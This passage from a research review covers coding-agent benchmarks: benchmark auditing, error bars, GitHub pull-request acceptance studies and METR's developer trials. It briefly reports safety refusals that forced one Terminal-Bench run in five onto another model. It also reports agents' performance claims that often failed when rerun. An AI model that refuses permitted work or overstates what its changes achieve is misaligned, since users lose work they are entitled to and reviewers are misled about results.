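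Applying the checklist to a benchmark takes experts' time, so later projects have used AI models for much of the checking. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents BenchGuard, which compares a task's instructions, reference solution and grader with one another. In one scientific benchmark, it found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors confirmed. Auditing 50 complex tasks cost less than $15.

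Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran a similar audit on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their auditor, Claude Opus 4.7, flagged at least one major fault in 25.7% of all tasks, 14.1% of coding tasks and 20.6% of tasks for agents. For example, some tasks ask for records to be sorted without fully specifying the order, though the test accepts only one, and others require a program that isn't installed. Faults in the computer set-up were almost absent from question-and-answer tests and more common in tasks with complicated software, which is consistent with combined tests being harder to build correctly.

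The auditor makes mistakes too. Human reviewers confirmed 73% of a sample of its major findings in full, and 91% at least in part. It also found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had repaired independently. It is accurate enough to flag possible faults for human review, but not to delete tasks automatically.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used automated scanners to search the records of agents' runs for faults in the benchmarks. The scanners found confirmed problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a person reading a random selection of records would probably have missed. However, the scanners also missed some faults, and their accuracy varied a lot between benchmarks and models.

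### How many tasks are enough?

FrontierCode's maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. At that price benchmarks tend to be small, and a small benchmark gives an imprecise score. The *standard error* is roughly how far a score would typically move if the makers had chosen a different set of equally suitable tasks. For a model that passes a share p of n tasks, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives

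standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

The table shows this for a model that scores 50% with one attempt per task. It also shows the smallest lead that chance would produce less than 5% of the time.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard error | Lead needed, different tasks | Lead needed, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 34 | 8.6 points | 24 points | 17 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6.2 points | 17 points | 12 points |
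| DeepSWE | 113 | 4.7 points | 13 points | 9 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 points | 6 points | 4 points |

(FrontierSWE gives partial credit, which usually makes its real standard error smaller.) Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

The last two columns differ because two models that attempt the same tasks face the same mixture of easy and hard ones. Neither can get ahead by drawing an easier set. Only the tasks on which the models have different results affect the comparison, and

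standard error of the lead = √((share of tasks with different results − lead²) / n).

Suppose model A solves 50 of 100 tasks and model B solves 60. If B solves everything A solves plus ten more, their results differ on 10 tasks, and the standard error of B's lead is √((0.10 − 0.01) / 100), or 3 points. The 10-point lead is very unlikely to be luck. If B instead solves 30 tasks that A fails and A solves 20 that B fails, their results differ on 50 tasks, and the standard error is 7 points. The same lead could easily be chance. A calculation that ignores which tasks each model solved gives 7 points in both cases.

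Real models fall between these extremes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is usually about the same as that of a single score, including on SWE-bench Verified. The last column of the table uses this rule. By this rule, Claude Fable 5's 3-point lead over GPT-5.5 on DeepSWE is too small to mean much, even though each model attempted every task four times.

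Repeated attempts at each task reduce the error from a model's inconsistency, but not the error from the choice of tasks. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, and making k attempts at each task multiplies the squared standard error by (1 + 2/k) / 3. Four attempts per task would then reduce a single-attempt standard error of 4.7 points to 3.3, and no number of attempts would bring it below 2.7.

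The formulas also assume that tasks are independent, but tasks from the same project often resemble one another, so a model that knows the project well may pass all of them. Miller found that accounting for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test. The 284 tasks in SWE Atlas come from only 18 projects, so its scores may be less precise than they would be with 284 independent tasks.

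Comparing models on the same tasks requires each model's result on every task. Many leaderboards publish only averages, so readers can use only the less precise calculation or Wang's rule of thumb.

### Finding out which part failed

When an agent fails a four-hour task, the fault may lie in the model, its tools, the background information it received, or the checks that should have caught its mistakes. Gorinova and colleagues argue that developers who have only the score must either guess which part failed or change one part at a time and repeat the long run.

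Gorinova and colleagues compare testing coding agents with testing ordinary software. A *unit test* checks one part of a program separately, and an *integration test* checks several parts working together. The integration test is closer to real use, but a failure doesn't show which part is broken. Programmers therefore write both kinds of test, and Gorinova and colleagues want both for coding agents.

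They answer two objections. The first is that a score for the whole job reflects real use. They agree, and object only to relying on that score alone. The second is that extra tests cost too much. They reply that choosing a system because of a misleading score costs more and that even one additional measure helps, but they give no figures to support this.

The comparison supports the critics of separate tests as much as their defenders. Programmers write integration tests because parts that work separately can fail together, as happened when GPT-5.6 Sol could fix every bug separately but not in groups. The parts Gorinova and colleagues mean are mostly pieces of the system around the model, such as its instructions and checking tools. They treat the model as a single part, tested by a short puzzle like those in HumanEval. Such a puzzle can't show which of the model's skills caused it to fail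 at a long task.

One set of tasks could provide both kinds of information if graders scored each skill on the same attempts. Raghavendra and colleagues come close to this in their refactoring tasks, where they report how many solutions pass the tests, how many meet the rubric, and how many do both. Suppose a benchmark of this kind gave the following results for 100 attempts:

| | Good code quality | Poor code quality |
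|---|---|---|
| Code works | 30 | 25 |
| Code doesn't work | 10 | 35 |

The separate scores are 55% for working code and 40% for quality, and the combined score is 30%. Because 25 solutions failed only on quality, improving quality alone could raise the combined score to at most 55%.

Agentic execution and tool use are harder to score this way, because a wrong early step can ruin every later one. It is better to repeat the task with one demand removed, for example by supplying a plan or naming the right tool. Feng and colleagues did this when they gave agents a human-written plan, and Snorkel AI did something similar with its guided tasks. Because the tasks stay the same, this method allows the more precise comparison.

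This kind of diagnosis triples the cost of running the benchmark because every task needs two extra versions. The groups of results also become small. If a model produces working code on 20 of 66 tasks, the share of those 20 that are also well written has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. Removing one demand can also make other parts of the job easier. Giving the agent a plan often also reveals which files to change, so a higher score wouldn't prove that planning was the weak skill.

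## Evidence from real software work

The people who run software projects decide whether to accept agents' code, and many of those decisions are public on GitHub. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) built AIDev from these records, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in 61,453 repositories by June 2025. They identified the pull requests by traces that agents leave, such as a branch name starting with "codex/" or a line crediting Claude as co-author.

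The paper is best known for finding that projects accept only 35% to 64% of agents' requests, depending on the agent, at a time when the best systems solved over 70% of SWE-bench Verified. That range comes from 7,122 requests in 856 popular projects, though Gorinova and colleagues cite it as if it covered all 456,000 requests. A table in the original paper gives slightly different rates from the text, along with a human comparison from those projects. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

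| Who wrote the request | Requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Merged, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,628 | 76.8% | 16.1% | 83% |
| OpenAI Codex | 2,686 | 65.3% | 21.3% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 101 | 52.5% | 32.7% | 62% |
| Cursor | 144 | 51.4% | 21.5% | 71% |
| Devin | 2,729 | 48.9% | 48.4% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,462 | 38.2% | 32.1% | 54% |

The merged and closed shares don't add up to 100%, presumably because the other requests were still open when Li and colleagues collected the data. Without those, Copilot ranks ahead of Devin. The projects merged only 77% of the human requests, so that is the fair baseline for agents. Dividing each agent's merge rate by the human rate, as METR did with its maintainers' decisions, would give Codex 85% and Copilot 50%.

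*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a release of the AIDev dataset with 932,791 pull requests up to August 2025. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 7.7 million by March 2026.

### Why an acceptance rate isn't a pass rate

People choose which tasks to give an agent on GitHub, whereas SWE-bench gives every model the same tasks. In Li and colleagues' sample, documentation made up 21% of Codex's pull requests but only 8% of those by humans, and projects merged 89% of Codex's documentation requests. Copilot had the largest share of bug fixes, at 42%, which may be one reason its merge rate was so low.

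People also repair an agent's work before merging it. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code. Projects merged 83.8% of them, but only 54.9% of the merged requests went in without further changes. About 46% of all the requests were therefore accepted as submitted. This is the closest figure here to a pass rate, though some of the other requests may have worked and needed only tidying.

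Often nobody else appears to review an agent's code. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from coding agents in AIDev and found that only 39.7% drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's. Of the requests that projects merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of opening. Merged code may therefore have been checked less than code in a benchmark, which at least runs its tests, even if they may be lenient.

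Russo also found that differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long a request waited for a decision, after adjusting for the agent, the size of the change and other visible features. Waiting times and rejection rates varied more between projects for agents' requests than for people's. An agent's overall rejection rate therefore depends partly on which projects use it.

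The choice of sample can change the rate just as much. Copilot's rate is 38.2% in the table above, 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), and 68.0% in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which kept only closed requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. Leaving out undecided requests explains part of the increase to 68.0%, since that alone raises the original 38% to 54%.

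A rejection also doesn't necessarily mean the code was bad. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), the most common pattern among unmerged pull requests was that reviewers barely engaged before someone closed the request.

### Running the merged code

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, collected 1,262 changes in which agents claimed to have made software faster or less wasteful, and ran some of the code themselves. In one change, Devin reported cutting a slow calculation in the scheduling program Cal.com from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer asked for a stricter speed test and another approved the change. The project merged it 1.1 hours after Devin opened it, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

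Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged changes. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests didn't cover. Six of 23 rejected changes delivered the claimed improvement.

Merged changes did what they were said to do more often than rejected ones (60% against 26%), so the projects' decisions seem to carry some information. The comparison is loose, though, because Qi and colleagues selected the two groups differently and tested the rejected changes in a smaller pilot. A project's history predicted acceptance much better than anything they recorded about the content of the change. Projects that had merged few of their earlier agent requests accepted 33% of these changes, while those that had merged many accepted 84%.

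### METR's randomised trial of early 2025

Acceptance rates also can't show whether an agent saved anyone time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this at METR between February and June 2025.

The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The finished work went through the project's normal review. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

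Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers for forecasts, and they predicted time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: overoptimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their code, the size of the projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge about each project that the AI lacked. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

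A model can be fairly capable and still cost an expert time. Suppose that a developer needs T minutes to do a task alone, and r minutes to prompt an agent, wait and check the result. If the result is usable with probability p, and the developer otherwise starts again from scratch, then

expected time with AI = r + (1 − p) × T,

which is less than T only if p is greater than r / T. With r = 20 minutes and p = 0.3, an expert who needs 60 minutes alone will average 62 with the agent. A newcomer who needs 180 minutes alone will average 146, a saving of 19%. The model's ability is the same in both cases. The trial measured what these tools did for these particular people, and Becker and colleagues warn against extending the result to unfamiliar code or small new projects.

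They also had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working unaided in some of the same projects, could often get the core of a task working but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. That fits the critics' account of what functional tests miss. The models are now far out of date, so the 19% isn't an estimate of these tools' present effect.

### Why the follow-up trial failed

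METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers both estimates unreliable.

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to join the trial. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. If AI saves 90% of the time on tasks like that and 10% on the rest, and only the rest enter the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

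METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't easily say how long any one task had taken. Some developers abandoned tasks when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say by how much.

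METR's attempts to find a cheaper method have produced widely varying estimates. METR (2026) had an LLM judge read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The implied speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but the transcripts covered only tasks for which staff had chosen to use the agent. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The gap may arise because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building a dashboard that few people need. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

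### Losing and regaining a stronger model

A temporary loss of access to Claude Fable 5 let Hua test whether a higher-scoring model is more useful than a lower-scoring one, which comparing AI with no AI doesn't show. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the model, a US export control directive cut off all access to it. Customers got it back on 1 July. In the meantime, most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

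Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those first three days, identifying them from requests in which Claude Code had named the model. Hua measured the share of their requests merged within seven days. Merge rates also change for unrelated reasons, so Hua subtracted the change among 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. For example, if the rate fell by 3 percentage points among Fable 5 users during the suspension and by 2 points among the others, the estimated effect of losing Fable 5 would be a 1-point drop.

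Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Developers with access used it for only some of their requests, and adjusting for that gives an estimated effect of 2.7 points on the requests that used it (−2.6 to 8.0). Hua also examined five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, but the merge rate of the developers who switched changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2). Their requests failed automated checks about as often as before. Projects later reverted only 17 of 5,878 merged requests from the Fable 5 users, too few to compare.

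This is the most direct evidence so far against reading a benchmark gain as a gain in finished work. But a merge was a very easy test to pass. Before the upgrades, 94.5% of the developers' requests were already being merged within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only 5.5 percentage points. In a sample of 2,019 requests from the suspension study, the request's own author made 95% of the merges. A developer with a weaker model might spend an extra hour correcting its code and still merge it, and Hua had no record of the extra time.

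The number of requests that developers merged each week has no such ceiling. It rose by 2.4% after an upgrade, relative to developers who didn't switch, with an interval from −4.9% to 10.2%. That interval includes a 10% increase in finished work, which would matter a lot to most companies, so the paper's title is too strong. The data also cover only about 1% of merged Claude Code requests, because the rest don't name the model in their descriptions.

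Hua's preferred explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. If so, SWE-Bench Pro could correctly rank the models on hard problems and still be a poor guide to how they compare in everyday work. The critics would instead say that the benchmark tests too little of the job. Much of the 10.8-point lead may also not reflect a real difference in ability, given how many of the benchmark's tasks were broken and how closely the leading systems scored once Scale AI's team had repaired it. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 led by only 1.6 points, though Hua attributes this largely to safety refusals, which caused one run in five to be handed to Opus 4.8.

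Hua's data also show that ranking models by acceptance rate can mislead. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5, although Opus 4.8 is the weaker model. When Hua compared pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, the gap shrank to 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. AIDev's table ranks agents by raw acceptance rate, without this adjustment, so it could mislead in the same way.

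Having an agent at all may make more difference than having the latest model. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that Microsoft engineers who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it is reporting partly on its own product. The researchers caution that a merged pull request isn't the same as the value it delivers, and developers can raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

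### Separating the model from its user

Each of these designs controls for some influences and leaves others mixed in with the model's ability:

| Design | What it holds steady | What it still mixes with the model's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rates by agent (AIDev) | very little | choice of task, user's skill, human edits, the project's review habits |
| Random assignment of tasks (METR's trials) | the developer and, on average, the difficulty of the tasks submitted | the developer's skill, time spent prompting and checking, which tasks people submit |
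| The same developers with and without a model (Hua) | the developer, and changes that affect everyone on the same day | which tasks go to the agent, corrections before merging, the model's speed and usage limits |
| Adopters' output (Microsoft) | the employer | how people divide up their work, and possibly their enthusiasm for new tools |

METR's maintainer study, by contrast, had the advantages of fixed tasks and no user involvement, but nobody was putting the patches to use. The Remote Labor Index also evaluates work completed without a user's corrections.

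None of the field studies tests whether combined benchmarks predict real work better than separate ones. Hua's main comparison is with SWE-Bench Pro, so it can't show whether a benchmark like FrontierCode would predict real work better. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning each real task to one of several models in the same harness, without telling the developer which one. They would record the time spent on corrections, have someone other than the developer review the code, and then check which benchmark's scores best predicted the results.
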